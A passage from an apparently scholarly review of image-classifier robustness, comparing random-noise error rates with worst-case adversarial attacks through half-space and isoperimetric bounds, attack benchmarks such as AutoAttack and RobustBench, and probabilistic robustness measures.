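At σ = 0.1, an ordinary noise test would find no errors for this classifier or for one twice as robust. To learn about adversarial distance, a tester has to raise σ until errors are common enough to count. This requires the stronger assumption that the boundary stays flat over a greater distance. The formula also ignores clipping, which changes the noise considerably at σ = 0.5.

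The formula applies to one image at a time, whereas noise tests usually report an average over a test set. At σ = 0.1, an average error rate of 1% could mean that every image fails on 1% of noise draws, so that each has an error at distance 0.23, or that 1% of the images always fail and the rest never do. Ford and colleagues examined how the error rate varied across images for a CIFAR-10 model they had trained and tested at σ = 0.1. About 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least 0.1%, so by the formula each of these has an error within distance 0.31.

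### The √d gap between random and worst-case changes

The first theorem on this gap is due to Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They measured noise tolerance as the largest radius at which at most a share ε of the points on a sphere around the image change the label. For a linear classifier, that radius lies between C₁√d and C₂√d times the adversarial distance, where

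C₁ = 1/√(2 ln(2/ε)) and C₂ = 1/√(1 − 12ε)

For ε = 1% the constants are 0.31 and 1.07. The half-space formula puts the true value at 1/2.33, or 0.43.

Their experiment agrees closely with that value. They trained a linear support vector machine to tell 4s from 5s in MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, after scaling each image to unit length. The average adversarial distance was 0.08 and the average noise radius was 0.97, a ratio of 12. With d = 784, the formula gives 0.43 × 28, which is also 12. Two polynomial classifiers with curved boundaries had ratios of about 11 and 10.

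Real networks are not linear, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to boundaries that curve only slightly. They also covered the cases between random noise and a full attack by restricting the attacker to a random subspace of m dimensions. With m = 1, the attacker can only scale a random direction up or down, and with m = d, the search is unrestricted. The smallest successful change is about √(d/m) times the adversarial distance, so an attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times as long.

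They tested this on 1,000 images for each of four convolutional networks, two small ones for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones for ImageNet. For subspaces from the full space down to d/100, the measured length averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. This is good evidence that random noise and attacks lie on one scale. For an ImageNet network, though, d/100 is about 1,500 dimensions, far more than a single random direction.

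Fawzi and colleagues called the theorem a "blessing of dimensionality" because a classifier can tolerate a lot of random noise even when the boundary is close. Ford and colleagues instead used the same relation to infer that the boundary must be close if a classifier makes even a few errors under large random noise.

### The ratio in other norms

For linear classifiers, the bounds of Franceschi and colleagues extend the √d ratio to every p from 1 to ∞. They give a ratio of order

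d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_p′ / ‖w‖₂

with 1/p + 1/p′ = 1. For p = 2 this is √d whatever the weights, but in other norms it depends on how the classifier spreads its weights over the coordinates. Here are the values of the expression for d = 3,072, using the limits for large d in the last row:

| Weights of the classifier | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one coordinate | 3,072 | 55 | 1 |
| Equal on every coordinate | 55 | 55 | 55 |
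| Random | 222 | 55 | 44 |

Among linear classifiers, one that uses only a single coordinate gives an L∞ attacker the smallest advantage over random noise (almost none) and an L1 attacker the largest.

This limits what a Gaussian noise test can show about L∞ attacks. A linear classifier with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 has an L2 adversarial distance of 0.23. If it uses a single coordinate, its L∞ adversarial distance is also 0.23, or 59 of the 255 intensity steps. With equal weights the L∞ distance is about 1 step, and with random weights about 1.3. Only the single-coordinate classifier would withstand the usual budget of 8 steps, though all three have the same noise error rate. Calculating an L∞ distance from the noise error rate therefore requires knowing or assuming how widely the weights are spread.

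Franceschi and colleagues assumed random weights in the estimate that matched their linear digit classifier and VGG-19. They defined noise tolerance as the radius at which 1.5% of uniform noise draws change the label. They fitted the estimate's one free constant, 0.72, on the digit classifier and reused it for VGG-19.

They also used the estimate to predict how coarsely one can round an image before VGG-19 changes its label. Rounding with step size Δ acts roughly like uniform noise of half-width Δ/2, and their estimate of the largest tolerable step is

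Δ = (2 · 0.72/√π) · √d · (L∞ adversarial distance)

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 388, so an image could keep its label after rounding to 8 levels (3 bits per channel) even if its L∞ adversarial distance were only a tenth of one intensity step. The prediction was a good approximation on 8,000 ImageNet images, most of which kept their label at around 3 bits. Franceschi and colleagues applied dithering, which adds small variations before rounding so that the rounding error behaves more like independent noise.

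### How flat the boundary has to be

Franceschi and colleagues assume that the decision boundary is "locally approximately flat" around x. This means that, within a ball of radius η around x, the boundary stays between two planes at distances (1 − γ)D and (1 + γ)D from x, where D is the adversarial distance of x. Both planes are parallel to the boundary at its nearest point to x. Under this assumption, the bounds for linear classifiers still apply if the lower bound is multiplied by 1 − γ and the upper bound by 1 + γ, provided that η is at least as large as the noise.

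That condition is strict. In the example with D = 0.23 and noise of length 5.54, γ = 0.1 means that the boundary may rise or fall by only 0.023 while it extends more than 5 units sideways. The bounds require this only for most points in the ball, so they still hold if the boundary has a few sharp bends in unusual directions.

The 2016 theorem of Fawzi and colleagues instead assumes a limit on the boundary's curvature. For a single random direction at d = 3,072, the boundary must bend no more sharply than a sphere with a radius of over 15,000 adversarial distances. With D = 0.23, that radius is about 3,600, whereas the space of CIFAR-10 images is only 55 across. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and nobody has verified it for a network. Fawzi and colleagues considered the curvature too difficult to estimate in high dimensions. They inferred that the boundary is nearly flat from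 the accuracy of their predictions and from two-dimensional cross-sections, in which it looked nearly straight except where the regions of three classes met.

### Networks compared with the linear prediction

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula directly. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network erred on 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to find the L2 distance D to the nearest error. The networks included ordinarily trained networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks trained with Gaussian noise, and an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10. Most results lay close to the line D = 2.33σ. Noise training and adversarial training each raised both σ and D. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the line, and its nearest errors were further away than its noise results predicted.

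Two features of the method make the fit look tighter than it would for single images. Each point in the plot is the median of 50 images, which smooths out much of the scatter. PGD can also miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter, and the search stopped at a distance of 1.

Two of their single-image examples show how large the scatter can be. In one, a CIFAR-10 network classified 0.21% of noisy copies at σ = 0.04 as "frog", and PGD found an error at distance 0.159. The formula gives 0.115, but Ford and colleagues print a prediction of 0.081, which corresponds to an error rate of 2.1%, so either the printed error rate or the printed prediction is probably wrong. In the other, an ImageNet network mistook 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda at σ = 0.08 for a miniature poodle. The formula predicts an error at 0.246, and an attack aimed at a particular wrong class found one at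 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. If the boundary at that distance were flat, the network would misclassify about 38% of noisy copies at the same σ, so either noise also causes errors on this image very often or the nearby boundary is not flat.

In two examples, Ford and colleagues plotted a two-dimensional slice containing the clean image, an error found by noise, and an error found by PGD. The two errors lay in one connected region, and the PGD error differed from its neighbours only in being closer to the clean image. Their appendix includes other slices in which the attack and the noise lead to different wrong classes, so the two kinds of error are one failure for many images but not all.

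Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, distinguish errors on clean images from errors in noise. On an artificial visual task with a known true boundary, their networks' ordinary test errors clustered near that boundary, but adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere, so clean test errors were a poor guide to where attacks would succeed. Restricting the attacks to realistic inputs removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. These results are consistent with a link between adversarial examples and errors in noise.

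### What the isoperimetric inequality bounds

So far the argument depends on a nearly flat boundary. Ford and colleagues also give one that does not, based on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975. Let μ, below one half, be the probability that Gaussian noise around an image lands in the error set. If one enlarges the error set by adding every point within a distance r of it, the probability of landing in the enlarged set is at least

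Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ)

This reaches one half when r = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ), so the median distance from a *noisy* image to the nearest error is at most this value, whatever the shape of the error set. The median equals this value when the error set is a half-space. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

The bound is the same expression as the half-space formula, but it limits the distance to the nearest error from a typical noisy copy, not from the clean image. Two hypothetical classifiers show the difference. The first is right everywhere within 5.71 of an image and wrong everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1 it errs on 1% of draws, and a typical noisy copy is only 0.17 from an error, as the bound requires. The clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times the distance that the half-space formula predicts. The second classifier's only errors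 fill a ball of radius 1 whose nearest point is 0.05 from the image. The whole ball lies within 2.05 of the image, and the noise has a typical length of 5.54, so noisy copies almost never land in it. The noise error rate is essentially zero, yet a change of 0.05 to the clean image can cause an error.

A 1% error rate at this noise level guarantees only that some error lies within 5.71 of the clean image, because only 1% of the noise draws are longer than that. Showing that an error lies as close as 0.23 requires evidence about the shape of the boundary, such as the comparison with the linear prediction.

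To measure how close real networks come to the bound, Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran PGD from every copy. For all five networks in this experiment, the median distance to an error was close to the maximum the bound allows. A network with the same error rate in noise therefore could not be much more robust around noisy images than these were. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the distances mainly by reducing the error rate in noise.

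A comparable theorem for clean inputs exists only for artificial data. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained 60 networks of three designs to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. They proved that if a classifier has error rate μ on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n, where n is the dimension. For n = 500 and μ = 1%, this limit is 0.10. Wherever they could measure a network's error rate, the average distance was close to the limit.

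One of their networks made no errors on 20 million random points, but an attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere was 1.25 apart. Even on data this simple, a network can therefore have an error rate too small to measure and still have errors nearby. But a network with a quadratic design suited to the task, trained on 50 million points, learned a boundary with no errors.

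Adversarial errors can also come from sources other than ordinary errors. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, proves limits that apply even to classifiers with no test error. If the classes lie close together relative to the perturbation size the attacker is allowed, every classifier will be vulnerable to some attacks.

### Noise error as a check on claimed defences

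If noise errors and adversarial examples are one failure, a defence that moves the boundary away from the images should also reduce errors in Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues tested this on several published ImageNet defences, which included image compression, bit-depth reduction, local pixel shuffling, denoising with a trained network, and random resizing and padding. Other researchers had already shown that these methods hid the gradient from standard attacks without removing the errors. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, whereas training on noise at σ = 0.4 did.

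In the conference version of the paper, Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019) propose test error in noise as a "computationally tractable evaluation metric" for defences. The test needs no gradient or search, so a defence cannot pass it by obstructing the search. At the time, adversarial training was the only defence Ford and colleagues knew of whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed.

The check was retrospective, since they already knew all these defences had failed. Failing it is a reason to suspect a defence, but passing it does not establish adversarial robustness. A defence that works can also fail the check, as one of their own models did.

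### Where the relation breaks down

That model is the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. It resists small L∞ changes much better than an ordinary network, yet it does worse in most kinds of noise. Ford and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
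| Pepper noise, p = 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise along the 100 main directions of variation in the data | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random smooth distortions | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The likely cause is thresholding. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a network can resist small perturbations by rounding each pixel to one or the other. With a threshold at half intensity, no L∞ change below 0.5 affects a purely black-and-white image. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes each pixel across the threshold with a probability of about 5%. About 37 of the 784 pixels then flip completely, so the rest of the network receives impulse noise instead of mild Gaussian noise. Because a threshold is highly nonlinear, neither the half-space formula nor the random-weights estimate applies. Thresholding is much less useful for colour photographs, which have many intermediate values.

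Having several classes also makes the formula inaccurate, even when every boundary is flat. Suppose an image lies 0.23 from the boundary with each of nine other classes, in mutually perpendicular directions. At σ = 0.1, each boundary alone would cause 1% errors, and together they cause 8.6%. Putting 8.6% into the formula gives a distance of 0.14 instead of the true 0.23.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, derive the correct multi-class version. It replaces Φ with a normal distribution in C − 1 dimensions for C classes, whose correlations come from the angles between the boundaries. They find that the boundaries in trained networks are far from perpendicular, so the errors overlap and one cannot simply add them up. They also show that the formula holds in high dimensions for other noise with independent coordinates,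 as long as no small group of coordinates dominates the sum. In their analysis of a quadratic classifier, which has a curved boundary, the error from treating the boundary as flat grows with both the noise level and the curvature. The linear approximation is therefore least reliable at the large σ that makes errors frequent enough to count.

### Evidence from newer models

Recent models still make errors in noise, as the argument assumes. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) reports that even light Gaussian noise can cause misclassifications, and that details of a network's design affect how often this happens. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) finds limited robustness in large general-purpose vision models and leaves adversarial perturbations to future work. Neither paper tests the formula, which requires measuring the noise error rate and the adversarial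 distance for the same images.

Attacks on newer networks give some indirect support. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on the same images at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, including classifiers built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Attacks became easier as resolution rose, measured by the mean squared change per coordinate. For the CLIP classifier on photographs of seeds, the change needed for attacks to succeed on 90% of images fell tenfold, from 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.73 × 10⁻⁷.

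Converted to L2 length, the same change grew from 0.15 to 0.29. For an adversarially trained EfficientNet, a convolutional network, the length was 2.9 at the lowest resolution and 3.2 at the highest, dipping to 1.8 in between. The attacks became less visible per pixel without becoming shorter overall. The half-space formula has no dimension term, so it would predict roughly this if the networks tolerated about the same σ at every resolution.

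Some theorems conclude that adversarial examples are inevitable by assuming that each class spreads its probability widely over the image space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also examined this assumption by estimating the volume each class occupies, and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the dimension grows. With their estimates, one prominent lower bound on the probability of a successful attack is negative and therefore uninformative. This objection does not apply to the argument from Gaussian noise, which assumes nothing about how real images are distributed. It requires only that the noise be Gaussian, which the tester can ensure.

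Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a rival geometric explanation. They studied the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for real images of one class. They argue that such a set fills so much of the space that every image lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy under L∞ attacks of 8/255. In the flat-boundary picture, the error set is a half-space, which has full dimension at any distance from the image, so dimension alone would not predict robustness. If the correlation is causal, the shape of the error set affects robustness in ways that the noise error rate does not capture.

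## The view that random noise and worst-case attacks test different things

The argument for keeping noise tests and adversarial tests separate is that noise tests measure how often errors occur, while adversarial tests check whether any error exists in the norm ball. An error can exist there even when noise causes errors too rarely for any feasible number of random draws to reveal one.

### An error 26 standard deviations away

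In the earlier example, the linear classifier with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 has its boundary at an L2 distance of 0.23 from the image. An attacker needs less than half of the usual L2 budget of 0.5 to cross it. The gradient of a linear score is the weight vector w, so a single gradient computation gives the direction, and a step of slightly more than 0.23 in the direction of −w causes the error.

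Suppose a tester adds Gaussian noise with a typical length of 0.5, about the same as the attacker's budget. In 3,072 dimensions, this means σ = 0.5/√3,072, or about 0.009. Only the component of the noise along w can change the label, and that component has the same standard deviation. The boundary is therefore about 26 standard deviations away (0.2326/0.00902), and the noise error rate is about 10⁻¹⁴⁶. No feasible number of random samples would be likely to reveal an error. Uniform draws from the L2 ball of radius 0.5 have an even lower error rate, about 10⁻¹⁶⁵.

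For the same classifier, the error rate climbs steeply as the noise gets longer:

| Typical length of the noise | σ | Standard deviations to the boundary | Noise error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 25.8 | 10⁻¹⁴⁶ |
| 1 | 0.018 | 12.9 | 2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| 2 | 0.036 | 6.4 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 3 | 0.054 | 4.3 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5.54 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 1% |

Extra draws at the original length help little. If none of n independent draws causes an error, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.03% for 10,000 draws. Even if the tester knows that the boundary is flat, the half-space formula rules out only errors closer than about 0.03. A million draws would raise that distance to 0.04, far short of the budget of 0.5.

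This distinction matters even when nobody is attacking the system. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, so they would almost certainly not distinguish this system from one that never fails. If a determined attacker can't make the system fail, that is much stronger evidence that it won't fail by chance.

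Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of that guide, makes the argument in terms of volume in a dissenting passage of *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, moves every coordinate by the full L∞ budget in the direction that raises the loss, which gives one point per image. Continuous noise has zero probability of landing exactly on that point because a single point has no volume, but most undefended models are very likely to misclassify it. Goodfellow argues that for security the volume of the errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and reuse them against other models.

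### Random noise as a sanity check on attacks

Carlini and colleagues wrote their guide after a series of published defences had failed under better attacks. Their checklist includes random noise as an attack, which they expect to be weak. For each image, the tester tries at least 10,000 random perturbations of the correct norm and checks that they succeed less often than white-box attacks, which have full access to the model.

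An attacker can choose any perturbation within the ball that a random draw could produce, so a competent attack should do at least as well as random sampling. If random noise causes an error on an image where the gradient attack found none, the attack needs improvement. A common cause of this failure is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless without removing the errors. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for results where a model appears more robust to a strictly stronger attacker than to a weaker one.

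An error found by noise in this check is informative, but we learn almost nothing about the model when noise finds none, since even the classifier with its boundary at 0.23 would pass every time. Carlini and colleagues also suggest a search that starts with random points far from the image and, after each error, looks only for smaller perturbations. They recommend running it on about a hundred images with a few hundred thousand samples each. This search is still guesswork, but it is more likely to find an error because it starts at perturbation sizes where errors are common.

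The checks need to compare results image by image. Suppose a gradient attack succeeds on 60% of images and noise succeeds on 5%. These averages look normal, but if noise succeeds on some images where the gradient attack fails, the attack is missing errors.

### Attack-based evaluation in 2026

AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, remains the standard test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to the advice of Carlini and colleagues, because it combines different kinds of attack and has no settings to tune. Its PGD variants start with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At fixed checkpoints, they halve the step size and resume from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stalled.

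One variant also replaces the usual loss. A model can make the gradient of that loss vanish by multiplying all its class scores by a large constant, which leaves every label unchanged. Croce and Hein take the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, and divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall, so the constant cancels out. They offer AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

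RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses AutoAttack for L∞ and L2 and a separate set of corrupted images for common corruptions, so it already treats the two kinds of robustness as separate results. It also accepts adaptive attacks, which researchers design against a particular defence. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed 186 of its adversarially trained models, published between 2018 and 2024:

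| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the L∞ group classified 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack. Small changes therefore still caused errors on about a fifth of the images it otherwise got right.

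Testing with a fixed perturbation budget ε measures robust accuracy only at that ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues proposed ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each image. The ensemble keeps the shortest distance that any of its attacks finds. The share of images whose distance exceeds ε is the robust accuracy at ε, so one run gives robust accuracy across the whole range of ε. They built ensembles for L0, L1, L2 and L∞, each with a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. They chose the attacks using a greedy procedure on 17 models, adding queries wherever they improved the result most per query.

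In tests of 13 other models at the standard budgets, the 12,000-query ensembles found at least as many errors as AutoAttack on all 13 in L2, on 10 in L1 and on 5 in L∞. For one ImageNet model with an L2 budget of 3, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new ensemble, so even the standard test can overstate robustness by several points. But the new ensembles contain only white-box gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that they can't reliably evaluate defences that obscure the gradient. AutoAttack's gradient-free component and the random-noise check are still useful for those defences.

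The curves also show how much a model's ranking depends on the budget and the norm. Of 20 CIFAR-10 models, 17 moved by at least five places as the L2 budget varied. The model that ranked first in L∞ came 16th in L2, 14th in L1 and 13th in L0. A single noise test could not have reproduced these rankings. Several noise tests could not have done so either if the models respond almost identically to Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, as a linear classifier with widely spread weights does.

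### Attackers outside the norm ball

Sensor noise doesn't depend on the classifier, so it points in the worst direction only by chance. For a camera in ordinary use, the relevant measure is the frequency of errors. A real attacker does choose the direction, but has little reason to stay within a norm ball. The standard adversarial test, which searches for the worst perturbation within a norm ball, therefore doesn't exactly match either situation.

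Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would have to make changes that people could not distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or add a border, because viewers only want to watch the fight. A spammer can design an image from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. An attacker can also submit unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and a defence that lowers accuracy on unmodified images makes it easier.

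Two simple attacks succeeded against the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which at the time had withstood many attempts to break it within its L∞ budget. An attack that could change background pixels by any amount, but no other pixels, reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Drawing lines across the digits at random angles caused an error after a median of six attempts, without using the gradient or any other knowledge of the model. Worst-case search in the norm ball had failed to break the defence, but random sampling found errors easily because it drew from a different set of images. The choice of which changes to allow can therefore matter more than whether the tester samples at random or searches for the worst case.

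Researchers still use the norm ball partly because it is convenient. If every change within ε preserves the true class, the tester knows the correct label of every point in the ball without asking a person. Goodfellow and his co-authors intended it as a toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems, but by 2018 the best defences had not done so. Carlini and colleagues accept that the norm ball is a poor model of real attacks but defend it as a useful minimum, since a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers.

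The weight each test deserves also depends on how often attackers are present. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That threshold was calculated using a ten-step attack. It would rise if a stronger attack lowered the defended model's accuracy further and the undefended model's accuracy under attack was already near zero.

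### Equal norms can look very different

Another objection is that the norm is a poor measure of visible change. Gilmer and colleagues show a set of images, taken from work by Wang and Bovik, that all lie at the same L2 distance from one photograph. Some look almost unchanged and others are badly degraded. Choosing a different ε can't fix this, since images of both kinds exist at each distance. How noticeable a change is also depends on how long people look and whether they have a reason to search for differences.

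They add that shifting an image by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is usually a large change in any p-norm. In a CIFAR-10-sized picture that is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes a column of 32 pixels, or 96 coordinates, from one end of the range to the other. The L2 length of this change is √96 ≈ 9.8, nearly 20 times the usual budget. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.18 has the same typical length before clipping, but it covers the whole picture in visible grain.

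Matching noise and attacks by L2 length puts the altered images at the same distance from the original, but does not make the changes equally visible or equally likely to obscure what the picture shows. This weakens comparisons between the two. If the perturbation is large, the original label may also no longer be correct.

### What larger noise can reveal

Supporters of the one-failure view can accept the 26-standard-deviation example and still reject the conclusion. The tester found no errors because the noise was too small, not because it was random. At σ = 0.1, the same classifier misclassifies 1% of draws. About 300 draws give a 95% chance of seeing an error, and 10,000 draws measure the error rate to within roughly 10%. Because the distance to the boundary changes slowly with the error rate, the half-space formula gives that distance to within about 2%, without a gradient.

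Real networks make enough errors under random noise to measure. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.15). It reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on test images with the same level of noise. They argue that a model that still fails under average-case corruption will not be robust in the worst case.

The two positions also share authors, as Nicholas Carlini and Justin Gilmer both worked on the paper by Ford and colleagues. The 2019 checklist recommends testing any defence that claims general robustness on Gaussian noise of increasing σ, provided that the model did not train on it. The checklist therefore uses noise at the attacker's budget to check whether the attack works, and noise at much larger σ to check whether the model has improved more broadly.

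The reply is convincing about scale, but it depends on the shape of the decision boundary between the image and its noisy copies. A successful attack produces an image that the model gets wrong, which anyone can check. A noise test at large σ produces errors far from the image and an estimate of where a nearer error should be. That estimate is also in terms of L2 distance, and converting it to L∞ requires knowing the model's weights.

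A weak attack can only overstate the adversarial distance, because every error it finds is real, whereas the noise estimate can be wrong in either direction. The estimate was too long for the panda image that Ford and colleagues examined and apparently too short for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

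## The view that random noise inside a norm ball is the right test in itself

For many uses, failures only need to be rare. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. A manufacturer is unlikely to train such a network to withstand every small change to every image, or to be able to prove that it had. To decide whether the car is safe to sell, the manufacturer still needs a failure rate to compare with an acceptable level of risk.

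Suppose a camera takes 30 images a second and each has an independent 1% chance of causing an error. The system then fails about every three seconds. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of error per image fails about once a year. An adversarial test does not distinguish between the two systems, because both have errors within the norm ball.

Regulation can also call for a failure rate. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) cites European machinery law, which requires a risk assessment that combines the probability of a hazardous event with its severity. The paper treats adversarial robustness as mainly a security matter, outside that assessment.

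### The failure rate and the threshold

The probabilistic robustness of an image x with correct label y is

PR(x) = P over δ from ω of (f(x + δ) = y)

where ω is a stated noise distribution, usually confined to a norm ball. Webb and colleagues introduced the measure in terms of its complement, the failure rate. They define a score

s(x′) = max over i ≠ c of (zᵢ(x′) − z_c(x′))

where the z's are the network's class scores and c is the class it assigns to the clean image. The label changes once s reaches 0, so the failure rate is P(s(x + δ) ≥ 0). As *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, this rate is zero if the noise cannot reach an adversarial example, and otherwise gives the chance of drawing one.

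An average over a test set does not show how the failures are spread across the images. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, therefore set a tolerance ρ for each image and count the images that meet it:

ProbAcc(ρ) = share of images with P(f(x + δ) ≠ y) ≤ ρ

They tested CIFAR-10 networks with uniform noise in the L∞ ball of 8/255, and with PGD attacks in the same ball:

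| Training | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy in noise | Accuracy under PGD | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

The third network has a ProbAcc(0.01) of 88.55%, meaning that it classifies that share of images correctly under at least 99% of random changes, yet PGD finds an error on almost every image. It scores higher than the adversarially trained network on ProbAcc(0.01) because its clean accuracy is higher. ProbAcc(0.01) divided by clean accuracy is about 98% for the adversarially trained network, 94% for the third network and 84% for the ordinary one.

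For a linear classifier, the ProbAcc(0.01) threshold is much weaker than an adversarial test. By the half-space formula, uniform noise from an L2 ball of radius ε causes errors on at most about 1% of draws if the boundary is at least 2.33·ε/√d away. At the usual L2 budget of ε = 0.5, with d = 3,072, that distance is 0.021. For this classifier, ProbAcc(0.01) is therefore the same test as adversarial robustness at a budget 24 times smaller. To match an adversarial test at 0.5, the tester would have to draw noise from a ball of radius 12.

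Robey and colleagues prove that, for two classes with Gaussian distributions, the best probabilistically robust linear classifier gives up an amount of accuracy that shrinks like 1/√d for any fixed ρ above 0. At ρ = 0 the loss does not vanish. They conclude that adversarial robustness reduces accuracy because it protects against a few rare events. But the distance that the threshold requires also shrinks like 1/√d, so the classifier gives up little accuracy in high dimensions partly because the requirement is weaker there.

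### Measures between the average and the worst case

Robey and colleagues extend the threshold from errors to the loss. Their ρ-essential supremum is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ, so it is a maximum that ignores the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. It is hard to optimise directly, so for training they replace it with the average loss over that worst fraction, which is never smaller than the ρ-essential supremum.

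Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, had proposed a different scale:

(E over δ of loss(x + δ)^q)^(1/q)

This q is unrelated to the p of the norm ball. At q = 1 the formula gives the average loss under noise, and as q grows it approaches the maximum loss. If the loss equals ℓ in a region that the noise hits with probability v, and is negligible elsewhere, the result is ℓ·v^(1/q). For a region with a one-in-a-million probability, this is a millionth of ℓ at q = 1, about a quarter at q = 10 and about 87% at q = 100.

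Rice and colleagues computed the measure for CIFAR-10 networks, with uniform noise in an L∞ ball of 0.03:

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The noise-trained network has the lowest loss at q = 1 and q = 10, and the adversarially trained network has the lowest from q = 100 onwards. The ranking changes well before the worst case, and a tester who measured only the average would miss the change. As Robey and colleagues object, q has no plain meaning, whereas ρ is the share of perturbations that may fail.

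### Estimating rare failures

If n random draws produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 5%. With 100 such draws, a tester can rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

Robey and colleagues drew 100 perturbations per image to measure average accuracy. If they used the same number for ProbAcc(0.01), an image could pass with one failure, and an image with a true failure rate of 2% would pass about 40% of the time. The average accuracy over the test set is much more precise because it uses a million draws, 100 for each of 10,000 images.

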